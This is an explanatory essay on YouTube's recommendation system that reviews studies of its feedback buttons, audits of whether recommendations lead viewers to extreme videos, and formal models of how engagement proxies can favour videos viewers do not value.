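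Mozilla paired the 30,314 videos that participants rejected with videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. For 44,434 of these pairs, 24 research assistants judged whether the later video was similar enough to count as a "bad recommendation". A machine-learning model assessed the rest of the 163 million pairs. The table combines the rates in Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022) with the reductions in Mozilla's *Does this button work?*.

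| Signal sent | Bad recommendations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The published rates cover "high-risk" pairs, and for most of the project the assistants received pairs chosen to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, so the 39 per cent is not the share of a person's recommendations that were unwelcome. The differences between the groups are more informative, and show that each button prevented some of the bad recommendations, but fewer than half.

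One participant removed a video from their history. It was about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week and what happened to her bones. Within a week, YouTube had recommended several videos with nearly the same title, including one about a father who ate 25 packs of silica gel, and it was still recommending such videos three months later.

YouTube objected that the study did not account for how its systems work. Its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers, spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. Mozilla concedes that a single click may not justify suppressing a topic permanently, and that what people watch afterwards may justify showing it again. YouTube describes "Not interested" as saying that a video "is not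 what you wanted to see at that time", which is a much weaker request than "stop recommending".

The reply explains the result but does not address the complaint. Concern about echo chambers is a reason not to let people block every opposing political view with one click, but it hardly applies to a topic like silica gel. If the buttons are not meant to filter out topics, viewers have no direct way to tell the ranker that they want to avoid one.

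A later paper, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, reports a very different result for the homepage. Automated accounts watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly applied a single control. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 per cent of the homepage recommendations on that topic on average. After that initial viewing, the accounts did little except reject the topic, whereas Mozilla's participants might press a button once and then go on watching similar videos. Together, the results suggest that YouTube responds to persistent rejection but that an occasional click has little effect when the viewing history favours the topic.

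The bots had much less effect on the watch-next panel, which changed little whether they watched the topic or rejected it, presumably because the panel depends heavily on the video that is playing.

### Short-run losses and long-run gains

Even if surveys and dislikes improve recommendations, a company might ignore them because they reduce engagement. The evidence on this depends on how long the company measures the effect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. They also measure the combined effect of many changes over six to twelve months by withholding them from a small group of users.

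In an unusually long experiment, Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking formula for a random group of users, chiefly the scores that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube had made the opposite change when it demoted tabloid videos, and its watch time fell before it recovered. People may take a while to tire of clickbait, so a two-week test would be too short to show the effect.

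These results are for quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is viewing it. The evidence for survey predictions is thinner. Several platforms reported at the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention (whether people keep coming back), but that others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. The correlation could also arise because people who already like a service rate its content more highly and stay longer.

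Many participants had found that content with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially in politics and health. This relationship is hard to measure from the posts people see. If a ranker selects posts that are either engaging or high in quality, the engaging posts in the feed will tend to be the worse ones, even if engagement and quality are unrelated in the full catalogue. Participants nevertheless thought there was often enough evidence to conclude that the relationship was real. Engagement from varied audiences, however, did tend to accompany higher quality. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that appealed to people of different political leanings were generally better than those that appealed to one side.

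Improving the ratings of individual posts does not necessarily make people happier with the service as a whole. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. But a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the changes and a group that had gone without them for six months. This comparison would miss any effect that reached both groups, for instance through changes in what publishers produce.

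Companies also choose which survey questions to ask. Participants said that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often got significantly different answers. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey made it look as if users backed a judgement the company had already made.

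### Satisfied with a false video

YouTube says that clicks, watch time, surveys and likes "work great" for topics such as music and entertainment, but that for news and science the quality of the information matters most. It gives the example of a viewer who is satisfied with a flat-Earth video.

For such a video, weighting the survey answers may let the model learn from believers who seldom respond and predict their high ratings more accurately. If the model predicts a 0.95 probability that a believer will be satisfied, the video clears the 0.75 threshold, and 20 minutes of viewing earn a reward of 19. For a sceptic with a probability of 0.1, the reward is zero. The recommender therefore learns to stop offering the video to sceptics and to keep offering it to believers, who are unlikely to press "Not interested".

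Surveys can still reduce the total audience for false claims, because many people do not enjoy such claims. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Some of the remaining views presumably came from people who thought the posts were worth their time.

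## Audits of whether recommendations lead to extreme videos, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, academic researchers began to test the claim that YouTube steers people towards extreme videos. They could not see the ranker or its logs, so each team observed some part of the process from outside, such as the comments people left, the videos they opened or the recommendations that automated accounts received. A study of one part can easily miss the others. For example, the watch-next panel might offer extreme videos that hardly anyone clicks on, or people might watch them without changing their minds. Viewers might also have found them through a search or a friend's link.

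### Commenters who moved to the alt-right

YouTube does not publish who watched a video, but anyone can see who commented on it, so Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels for *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019). The alt-right channels promoted white nationalism. "Alt-lite" channels disowned white supremacy but often flirted with its ideas. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, including Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily taking extreme positions. For comparison, they added 68 media channels, such as Vox and GQ.

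The team then followed people who, as of 2017, had commented only on the alt-lite and the Intellectual Dark Web. Of those it could still track in 2018, about 12 per cent had by then commented on an alt-right video, compared with about 5 per cent of people who had started on the media channels. Of everyone who commented on alt-right videos in 2018, roughly 40 per cent had once commented only on the two milder groups.

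This is good evidence that people moved, but it doesn't show why. Alt-right channels' videos from 2015 had 17 million views and those from 2018 had 106 million, so anyone who followed politics on YouTube became more likely to come across one. People also moved the other way, from the alt-right to the milder groups and the media channels. Comments are an imperfect record because few viewers leave them and some are hostile, although the team read 900 and found only 5 that criticised the video.

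To see whether recommendations could explain the movement, Ribeiro and colleagues collected over two million of them between May and July 2019, without logging in. They then simulated a viewer who followed five in a row at random. At the time, YouTube recommended related channels as well as videos. A simulated viewer who started on an alt-lite channel and followed channel recommendations came across the alt-right about 4 per cent of the time. With video recommendations, which fill the watch-next panel, the figure was 0.05 per cent. Even that is probably too high, because the simulation ignored recommendations that led outside the 349 channels, which made up more than three-quarters of the total.

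The paper found a clear migration of commenters but almost no route to the alt-right through the panel, at least for a visitor with no history. When Ribeiro presented the paper at a conference in January 2020, he agreed that it was "very hard to make the claim" that YouTube or its recommender had caused the radicalisation, according to Tubefilter (2020).

### The argument over logged-out accounts

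In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) used the same kind of data to argue against the radicalisation theory. They recorded the recommendations that an anonymous visitor would see beside videos from 816 political channels, sorted the channels into 13 groups, and estimated how many recommendations led from each group to the others. Mainstream news gained the most from these recommendations. White-nationalist and conspiracy channels received almost none, and most of the recommendations beside their own videos led to mainstream or partisan news. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content.

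Critics objected that YouTube can personalise very little for a visitor with no history. Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization* reports that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought this undermined the whole design. Tufekci mocked anyone "pretending to study recommendation algorithms without being logged in".

Ledwich and Zaitsev argued that logging in would make no drastic difference, and cited YouTube's 2019 paper on its multitask ranker in support. But that paper says the ranker uses the viewer's history, demographics and location, as McCann pointed out in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*. McCann thought Ledwich and Zaitsev's findings were valuable but applied only to people new to the site.

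According to CJR, Ledwich replied that much of the opposing research also used anonymous data. He was right, and Ribeiro's simulation is one example. Where the two papers measured the same thing, they largely agree that an anonymous visitor who followed the watch-next panel in 2019 would rarely have reached a far-right channel.

### What real people watched

Records of real viewing avoid the problem of blank accounts. In the largest such study, published in 2021, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Most of the news they watched on YouTube came from mainstream, largely centrist sources. Viewers of far-right channels were a small and stable share of the news audience. The audience for "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive politics, grew steadily, but the team found no clear evidence that these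 channels led viewers to the far right. People's YouTube viewing tended to match their browsing elsewhere on the web.

Browsing records also show which page someone was on before they opened a video. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the 2021 study, 36 to 39 per cent of views of anti-woke and far-right videos came from another YouTube video and 36 to 41 per cent came from outside YouTube. Recommendations and links on other sites therefore both mattered. The records do not include videos that YouTube recommended but people ignored.

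Chen and colleagues recruited 1,181 American adults to install a browser extension that logged every video they opened and the recommendations shown beside it, for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. Using lists from earlier researchers and anti-hate groups, they labelled 322 channels "alternative", meaning they present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and 290 "extremist". The alternative channels included Joe Rogan's, which accounted for more than a fifth of viewing time in that group, and the extremist channels included that of the white supremacist David Duke.

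Over those months, 15 per cent of participants watched an alternative channel and 6 per cent watched an extremist one. Only 0.6 per cent of participants, about seven people, accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels, so estimates of how such viewers behave are uncertain. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind accounted for 93 per cent of the views of alternative videos and 85 per cent of the views of extremist ones.

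The heaviest viewers also tended to have scored high for hostile sexism in a 2018 survey. Chen and colleagues' model predicts 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week for someone with the lowest score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. The recorded viewing cannot have caused these attitudes, because the survey took place two years before it. Earlier viewing might have, since some participants had presumably watched such channels for years.

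Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit hole" events, in which a recommendation takes someone to more extreme material than they had sought out. They applied four conditions in turn:

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Its channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
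| They did not subscribe to its channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only one visit in 10,000 met all four conditions, and only one in 50,000 ended on an extremist channel. The share of people is less reassuring, because 3 per cent of YouTube's roughly 250 million users in the United States would be 7.5 million people in a few months.

The last two conditions also exclude existing subscribers, however they first found the channel. Someone who discovered an extremist channel through the panel in 2017 and subscribed to it would appear in this study as a dedicated fan. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people most open to such videos may have been radicalised before 2019, and treat their count as a lower bound.

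Chen and colleagues say that non-subscribers rarely see recommendations for extremist channels. Subscribers to these channels were about 3 per cent of participants and received 45 per cent of the recommendations for extremist videos. More than half therefore went to non-subscribers, but there were so many of them that each saw very few.

### Bots with a viewing history

Records of real viewing make it hard to separate what YouTube offered from what the viewer had already shown an interest in. A bot audit can separate them because the researchers choose what each automated account watches. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) describes bots with a viewing history as a middle ground between blank accounts and real people. Like people, they receive personalised recommendations, but they have no tastes of their own that could explain where those recommendations lead.

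Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran the largest audit of this kind, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). They assigned each of 100,000 bots one of five political positions, from very left to very right, and had it watch 100 matching videos for 30 seconds each. Each bot then recorded its homepage, opened one of those 100 videos, and followed the "Up Next" recommendation 20 times in a row, as if autoplay were running.

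To place a video on the political spectrum, the team looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed, and calculated:

slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

If the counts were 5 on the left and 45 on the right, the slant would be 40/50, or 0.8. The team classed a slant of 0.6 or higher as very right.

The homepage reflected the training. Its first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5 per cent of very-right bots and a very-left video for 58 per cent of very-left bots. Following the recommendations changed slant very little. For very-right bots, the average slant of the very-right videos they watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79 along the trail, and for very-left bots the equivalent average went from −0.75 to −0.79.

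These averages could not have risen far, because they include only videos in the bot's own category, which on the right means scores between 0.6 and 1. Slant also measures who shares a video, not how extreme its claims are, so a mainstream conservative talk show and a white-nationalist channel could both score 0.8.

Haroon and colleagues looked for recommendations of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as politically problematic. The proportion of recommendations for these channels grew as the bots followed the trail further, most of all for very-right bots. It never exceeded 2.5 per cent, yet 32 per cent of all bots and up to 40 per cent of very-right ones encountered at least one such channel. A small share can reach many viewers because each step is another chance to encounter one. If each step has an independent 2.5 per cent chance of leading to such a channel, the chance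 of reaching at least one in 20 steps is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent.

The list includes white-nationalist and QAnon channels, but also socialist, religious conservative and Intellectual Dark Web ones, so a lecture by Jordan Peterson would count. The growing share is therefore weaker evidence of a path to extremism than it appears. The bots also accepted every suggestion, but a person can stop watching or choose another video.

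Two smaller audits seem to disagree about whether YouTube steers far-right viewers toward extreme videos. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* tested personalised recommendations on YouTube and two other sites, and found that YouTube promoted extreme material after an account interacted with far-right videos. But Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, concluded that YouTube pulls people away from the extremes.

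In the winter of 2022–23, Ibrahim and colleagues ran bots on 360 new accounts. Each bot watched 30 videos of one political type, then 30 from a newly assigned group. The team recorded the homepage after every video. After a single far-right video, half of the recommendations that the team could classify were far right, and some of the rest were from the ordinary right. Bots that watched ordinary left-wing or right-wing videos were recommended almost nothing from the far left or far right. The homepage recommendations moved bots away from both extremes, and more strongly from the far right than from the far left.

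The title's claim of a left-wing lean rests partly on what brand-new accounts were recommended. Of the news and politics videos on their homepages, 42 per cent were on the left and 6 per cent on the right, but news and politics videos made up only 3 per cent of all the recommendations.

The two audits use different baselines, which helps reconcile their findings. A homepage where half the videos are far right is much more extreme than a new account's homepage, but much milder than the viewing history of a bot that has watched only far-right videos. Whether YouTube amplified the far right in this case depends on which baseline is used.

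### Counterfactual bots

The most useful comparison would be with what the same viewer would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to approximate this with sets of identical bots. They began with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, and took runs of 120 videos that one person had watched. They chose 125 of these runs and did the following with each:

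1. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60 videos in the person's record. YouTube then had the same viewing history for all four.
2. For the next 60 videos, one bot went on copying the person's record.
3. The other three bots ignored the record and followed a rule. One always took the top video in the watch-next panel, one picked at random from the panel's first 30, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
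4. The team compared how partisan the second 60 videos were for each bot.

The difference between the copying bot and one of its twins is the team's measure of the person's own preference:

preference = partisanship of the person's path − partisanship of the recommended path

In a hypothetical example, zero is the political centre and positive scores are on the right. The person's second 60 videos average 0.20, while those of the twin that always took the top recommendation average 0.08. The difference of 0.12 means the person went further right than the panel would have taken them. If the twin had averaged 0.30, the difference would be −0.10, meaning the panel would have taken the person further right than they went on their own.

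The 125 runs came from 32 centrist viewers and 93 viewers of far-right news. The team oversampled the far-right viewers because they supplied only about 1 per cent of the full set of runs. For centrists, the four bots ended up watching similar material. For far-right viewers, the three rule-following bots watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers. Each far-right video in the first half widened the difference by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09. The homepage was more moderate than the panel, and the panel's top video was more moderate than the rest of the panel.

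A second experiment tested how long a history of far-right viewing affects recommendations. One bot in each pair switched to moderate videos while the other continued as before. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the switching bot's panel within about 30 videos, whether it had previously followed a far-right viewer's history for 30 videos or 120. They persisted on the homepage, and did so for longer after the 120-video history.

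These findings are compatible with the larger bot audit, because recommendations to a right-wing viewer can lean right, as Haroon and colleagues found, but less far right than the videos the viewer chooses.

But YouTube also influences what Hosseinmardi and colleagues call preference. The first bot copies a real viewer's history, which includes videos the viewer picked from the recommendation panel. Suppose a panel lists 29 ordinary videos and one from a white-nationalist channel, and the viewer clicks on that one. The bot that picks at random will nearly always get an ordinary video. The method then attributes the difference to the viewer's preference, even if they would never have found the channel without the panel. The experiment shows that blindly following recommendations led to milder viewing than these people's actual habits, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended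 nothing.

The way the team grouped people may also have enlarged the difference. They seem to have classified each person using all 120 videos, including the 60 on which they then compared the bots. Viewers who lost interest in the far right halfway through would therefore have been less likely to be in the heaviest group, leaving mostly those who kept watching.

### Whether recommendations change opinions

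Critics worry that recommendations change what people believe, which audits of what people see don't measure. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested for this effect in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, linked by recommendations collected from YouTube.

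In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their political views and came back a week later to watch videos. Each started with a randomly assigned video, then chose the next from a list of four until they had seen five. For some participants, each list had three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other side. For the rest, it had two of each. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed at the same level or became steadily more extreme.

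The slanted lists changed which videos people chose and how long they spent on the site. Neither these lists nor the increasingly extreme sequences had a detectable polarising effect on people's views of the policy, their hostility to the other party or their trust in the media. The randomly assigned first video did affect the views of moderates, so the survey questions were sensitive enough to pick up a change.

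The experiments tested a single session of 15 to 30 minutes, whereas the critics describe a process that takes months or years. Average results can also miss rare cases. If one person in a thousand were susceptible, the four experiments together would have included about nine such people, too few for even a dramatic change in them to affect the results. Liu and colleagues accept both limits, and say that their evidence counts against mass radicalisation but not against the possibility that some people are radicalised.

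The audits can only test the recommender that YouTube is running at the time. Liu and colleagues instead set the slant of the recommendation lists themselves and made it stronger than YouTube's, so their result depends less on how YouTube's ranker behaved that year.

### Why a count of studies points the other way

Most of the studies so far found little sign that recommendations lead ordinary viewers to extreme videos. But in an earlier review, *Systematic review*, Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022) found 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommender leads people to problematic content. Fourteen concluded that it does, seven had mixed results, and two concluded that it does not.

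The difference comes partly from timing, because Yesilada and Lewandowsky searched for studies in November and December 2020, before any of the large bot audits. It also comes from the range of topics they included. Only nine of the 23 studies were about extremist or radicalising videos, and the others covered subjects such as vaccines, conspiracy theories and videos unsuitable for children.

Their definition was also broad, since a study could count against the recommender if YouTube recommended one problematic video to someone already watching another. A system that relies heavily on the current video will recommend similar videos on almost any subject. Chen and colleagues would not have counted the same event as a rabbit hole, because the viewer had not moved to anything more extreme. The broad definition is useful for finding out whether YouTube keeps supplying anti-vaccine videos to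 people who already watch them. Chen and colleagues' definition is better suited to studying recruitment, which involves viewers who start out watching something else.

The two vaccine studies in the review show how much the choice of question can affect the answer, since their findings can both be true of the same recommender at the same time. One found that anti-vaccine videos led to more anti-vaccine videos. The other found that YouTube recommended more pro-vaccine videos than anti-vaccine ones.

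Only 4 of the 23 studies used accounts with a history, so most had the limitation that Ledwich and Zaitsev's critics complained of. Yesilada and Lewandowsky also assumed that all the studies were of equal quality. Their count shows that by 2020 many researchers had found problematic videos reachable through recommendations, but it is weak evidence of how often recommendations led real viewers to them.

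### The missing evidence from before 2019

Nearly all the audits examined YouTube after January 2019, when it began to demote borderline videos. Ribeiro and colleagues collected their recommendations a few months later, Chen and colleagues in 2020, and the counterfactual bots copied users' viewing from 2021 and 2022. If the demotions worked as YouTube says, these teams would have found few recommendations of extreme videos even if the earlier ranker had promoted such videos heavily.

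The data from earlier years are much more limited. Ribeiro's comment data and Hosseinmardi's 2021 study of browsing both cover the period that worried the critics, but neither recorded what YouTube was recommending. The press tests and Pew's study did record recommendations, but only for accounts with no history. One study in Yesilada and Lewandowsky's review found that YouTube suggested conspiracy videos less and less often over time, although it still suggested them to people who were watching one. That finding and YouTube's own report of a 70 per cent fall in viewing from such recommendations suggest that the earlier ranker recommended considerably more of this material, but they do not show how many people were drawn into watching it.

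Hosseinmardi's team found that the share of far-right viewers was stable from 2016 to 2019. This is the best evidence that recommendations did not lead large numbers of people to far-right videos in those years, because the share should have grown if they had. Ribeiro's figures are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. Alt-right videos posted in 2018 got about six times as many views as those posted in 2015, while views of the media channels' videos rose by only half. Both studies may be right, because they used different lists of channels and views can also grow when the same people watch more. YouTube's logs from those years could show what it recommended to these viewers and how they responded, but no outside researcher appears to have had access to them.

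The audits also leave out the effect on video makers. A bot that only watches videos cannot detect changes in what people decide to make. A ranker could give every viewer milder videos than they would have chosen and still send extreme channels enough viewers to make them worth running. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) argues that extremism on YouTube depends on what producers supply and what audiences demand, as well as on what the algorithm delivers.

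More recent evidence is scarce, partly because outside researchers have lost one of their main tools. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), audits of YouTube multiplied largely because its API, an interface through which other software can request data, gave researchers what they needed, but it no longer does. The main audits also tested the homepage and the recommendation panel, whereas most organic views now come from the Shorts feed, according to Metricool's 2026 figures. In that feed, people swipe to the next video instead of choosing from a list.

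AI agents may make audits more realistic. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) gave 1,120 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, fixed political and demographic profiles and had a language model decide what each would like, follow or ignore. Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of YouTube. On YouTube, an agent could choose from the titles in the panel as a person with given views might, instead of taking the top video 20 times in a row. Researchers could then compare what the same agent watches with and without the panel, though they would first need to check that it chooses as real viewers do.

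## Why a combination of proxies can still reward the wrong videos

The audits recorded what YouTube recommended, but not the scores behind the recommendations. Researchers can also study the problem by modelling such a ranker and calculating what it would choose. These calculations show that a ranker can favour videos its viewers do not value, even if its predictions are accurate and its designers want only to please people. The models rest on simplified assumptions, and researchers have tested most of the calculations only on simulated viewers, if at all.

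### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose the score a ranker gives each video is the sum of two things:

proxy = value + pull

Value is how glad a particular viewer would be to have watched the video. Pull is whatever else attracts or holds their attention, such as a lurid title or a long-delayed punchline. The ranker has access only to the sum of the two. Suppose value and pull each follow a bell curve with an average of zero across videos, and value has a standard deviation of 1.

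The ranker scores 1,000 videos and picks the highest. If it could see value directly, its pick would have an average value of 3.24. Otherwise the result depends on the standard deviation of pull, σ, and on the correlation between pull and value, ρ:

winner's expected value = 3.24 × (1 + ρσ) / √(1 + σ² + 2ρσ)

| Standard deviation of pull | Correlation with value | Winner's value | Winner's pull |
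|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.45 | 5.80 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.40 | 5.63 |

In the second and third rows, the proxy is flawed but still useful, because the winner is much better than a random pick, although in the third row four-fifths of its score comes from pull. In the last row, videos with strong pull tend to be less valuable, and the winner is worse than a random pick.

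The sign of the result depends on 1 + ρσ, so the winner is worse than a random pick only if ρ, the correlation between pull and value, is below −1/σ. If pull has a standard deviation of 2, ρ must be below −0.5. If pull varies no more than value does, the winner cannot be worse than a random pick.

There seems to be no public estimate of either quantity for YouTube, and both probably vary by subject. Platform staff have reported that more engaging content tends to be lower in quality, especially in politics and health. A formula that recommends good bread recipes could still recommend poor medical advice about a lump.

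### What extra signals can fix

A multitask ranker combines several proxies, which helps if they go wrong for different reasons. A phone left playing beside a sleeping owner adds watch time but no like, and someone who likes a friend's video without watching it adds a like but no watch time. Averaging the signals makes such errors partly cancel out. (YouTube's 2019 combination function multiplied its predictions, but the logarithm of a product is a sum, so similar reasoning applies.)

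Suppose each signal equals a video's value plus a separate error with a standard deviation of 2. The middle column of the table shows the value of the top-ranked video when the ranker averages several such signals. In the last column, all of a video's signals also share a second error, which is unrelated to value and also has a standard deviation of 2.

| Signals averaged | Separate errors only | Separate errors and a shared pull |
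|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| Unlimited | 3.24 | 1.45 |

Adding more signals can bring the ranker arbitrarily close to the best possible choice if their errors are separate, but it can't raise the ranker's result above 1.45 if the signals share an error. A video that flatters its viewers' politics may cause this kind of shared error, because it can raise clicks, watch time, likes and shares together.

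Adding signals can even lower the winner's value. If the shared pull has a correlation of −0.6 with value, the winner's value is −0.25 with one signal and approaches −0.40 as the number of signals grows. This happens because extra signals average out the separate errors, which had made the ranker's choices partly random, and random choices are better here than choices that follow the shared pull.

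Adding one signal without the pull helps more than adding any number of signals with it. If a ranker scores videos by value plus pull, the winner's value is 1.45. Averaging that score with a survey rating that is free of the pull, but has an error just as large, raises the winner's value to 1.87. This is a good reason to collect survey ratings despite their noise, but whether they are free of the pull depends on what "value" means. If it means the viewer's enjoyment, a survey may be nearly free of the pull. If it means accuracy, a viewer's agreement with a false video is itself a pull, and it raises the survey rating along with the other signals.

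### Viewers who watch more than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain where pull might come from in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that people do what they want to do.

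Each viewer in the model has a considered self and an impulsive self. The considered self gains an average of v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video it still wants more with probability q. Each video also takes time the viewer could have spent on something else worth W. The viewer may keep watching even after the considered self has had enough, because after each video the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

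The considered self wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and the impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more, which cost time and give nothing back. That leads to two formulas:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
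|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that raised p step by step would see sessions grow from two videos to six, and then see the viewer quit without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to going "cold turkey". But sessions also grow to six videos if p stays at 0 and the platform finds material that interests people for longer, raising q to 5/6. The viewer's net benefit is then 12. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of these has happened.

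They prove that if the most engaging selection of content differs from the most beneficial one, the most engaging selection must either be more moreish or hold the viewer's interest for longer while giving less value per video. Goodrow's ten-minute bow-tie video may be an example of the second kind, since it takes longer to give viewers what they came for.

Engagement can also be a good guide. If p is at most α for all the available content, and the average value per video is always within β of some figure v₀, then maximising engagement costs the viewer at most:

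2β × (videos watched under the best selection) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If α is 0.05, β is 0.1, v₀ is 3 and the best selection keeps people watching for five videos, the loss is at most 1.16, out of a net benefit of about 10. A service that offered only piano lessons of similar quality might meet these conditions, but YouTube as a whole almost certainly doesn't, because it mixes lectures, gossip and football highlights.

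An extension of the model covers the watch-next panel, with YouTube as the example. Having to choose the next video interrupts the impulsive self, but each thumbnail is another chance to tempt it. If each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, a panel of 5 videos tempts the viewer 41 per cent of the time and a panel of 20 does so 88 per cent. A longer panel also gives the considered self better options. The panel that maximises engagement is usually longer than the one that is best for the viewer, though Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where a longer panel leaves the viewer better off and watching less.

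### What the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that are accurate but incomplete. The designer cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system maximizes an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

One example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, but their squares can add up to no more than 100, so each further increase in an attribute uses up more of this limit. The designer measures only the first two attributes because the others are harder to observe.

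Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises the two measured attributes, revenue and engagement quality, together at the expense of the other two, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four stand at 5. The system continues past this point because its objective is still rising. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with 7.07 for each measured attribute and zero for the others, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective was good.

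More generally, if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective falls to its lowest possible level. Total utility also falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer includes, if two conditions hold. A missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical conditions are met.

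The first condition matters a great deal. In the example, adding diversity to the objective would bring the final total to 17.3, higher than at the start, even though well-being falls to zero. Adding a task can therefore be well worthwhile even if the objective remains incomplete.

The theorem also assumes that sacrificing a neglected attribute always frees resources the system can use. This is plausible for some videos, since an invented conspiracy may hold more attention than the truth. But a baking lesson gains no viewers by giving the wrong oven temperature, so a ranker would not favour it for that error. The theorem therefore applies better to subjects where accuracy and attention conflict than to YouTube in general.

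### When creators adapt

So far the supply of videos has been fixed. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators choose what to make. Each decides how much to invest in quality, which viewers like, and how much to use gaming tricks such as clickbait, which they dislike. Both raise engagement, and tricks are the cheaper way to do it. In the simplest version:

viewer's benefit = baseline + quality − gaming/t

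engagement = quality + gaming

Here t is the viewer's tolerance for tricks. The platform recommends the most engaging item among those that would make the viewer no worse off than if they left, and creators compete to make that item.

Suppose the baseline is 1, t is 1 and tricks cost nothing. A creator who puts no effort into quality can use tricks up to a level of 1 before viewers would rather leave, and one who used fewer would lose the recommendation to a rival. A creator who invests 0.5 in quality can use tricks up to 1.5 and outrank them both. Competition therefore reduces the viewer's benefit to zero. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, and viewers would keep the baseline benefit of 1. In this example, engagement ranking produces higher-quality videos but leaves viewers worse off, because the tricks cancel out both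 the added quality and the baseline benefit.

Random recommendation does strictly better than engagement ranking when viewers are alike and the baseline is positive. If the baseline is zero or negative, both methods give viewers no benefit. When viewers differ in their tolerance, engagement ranking does better in some cases and worse in others.

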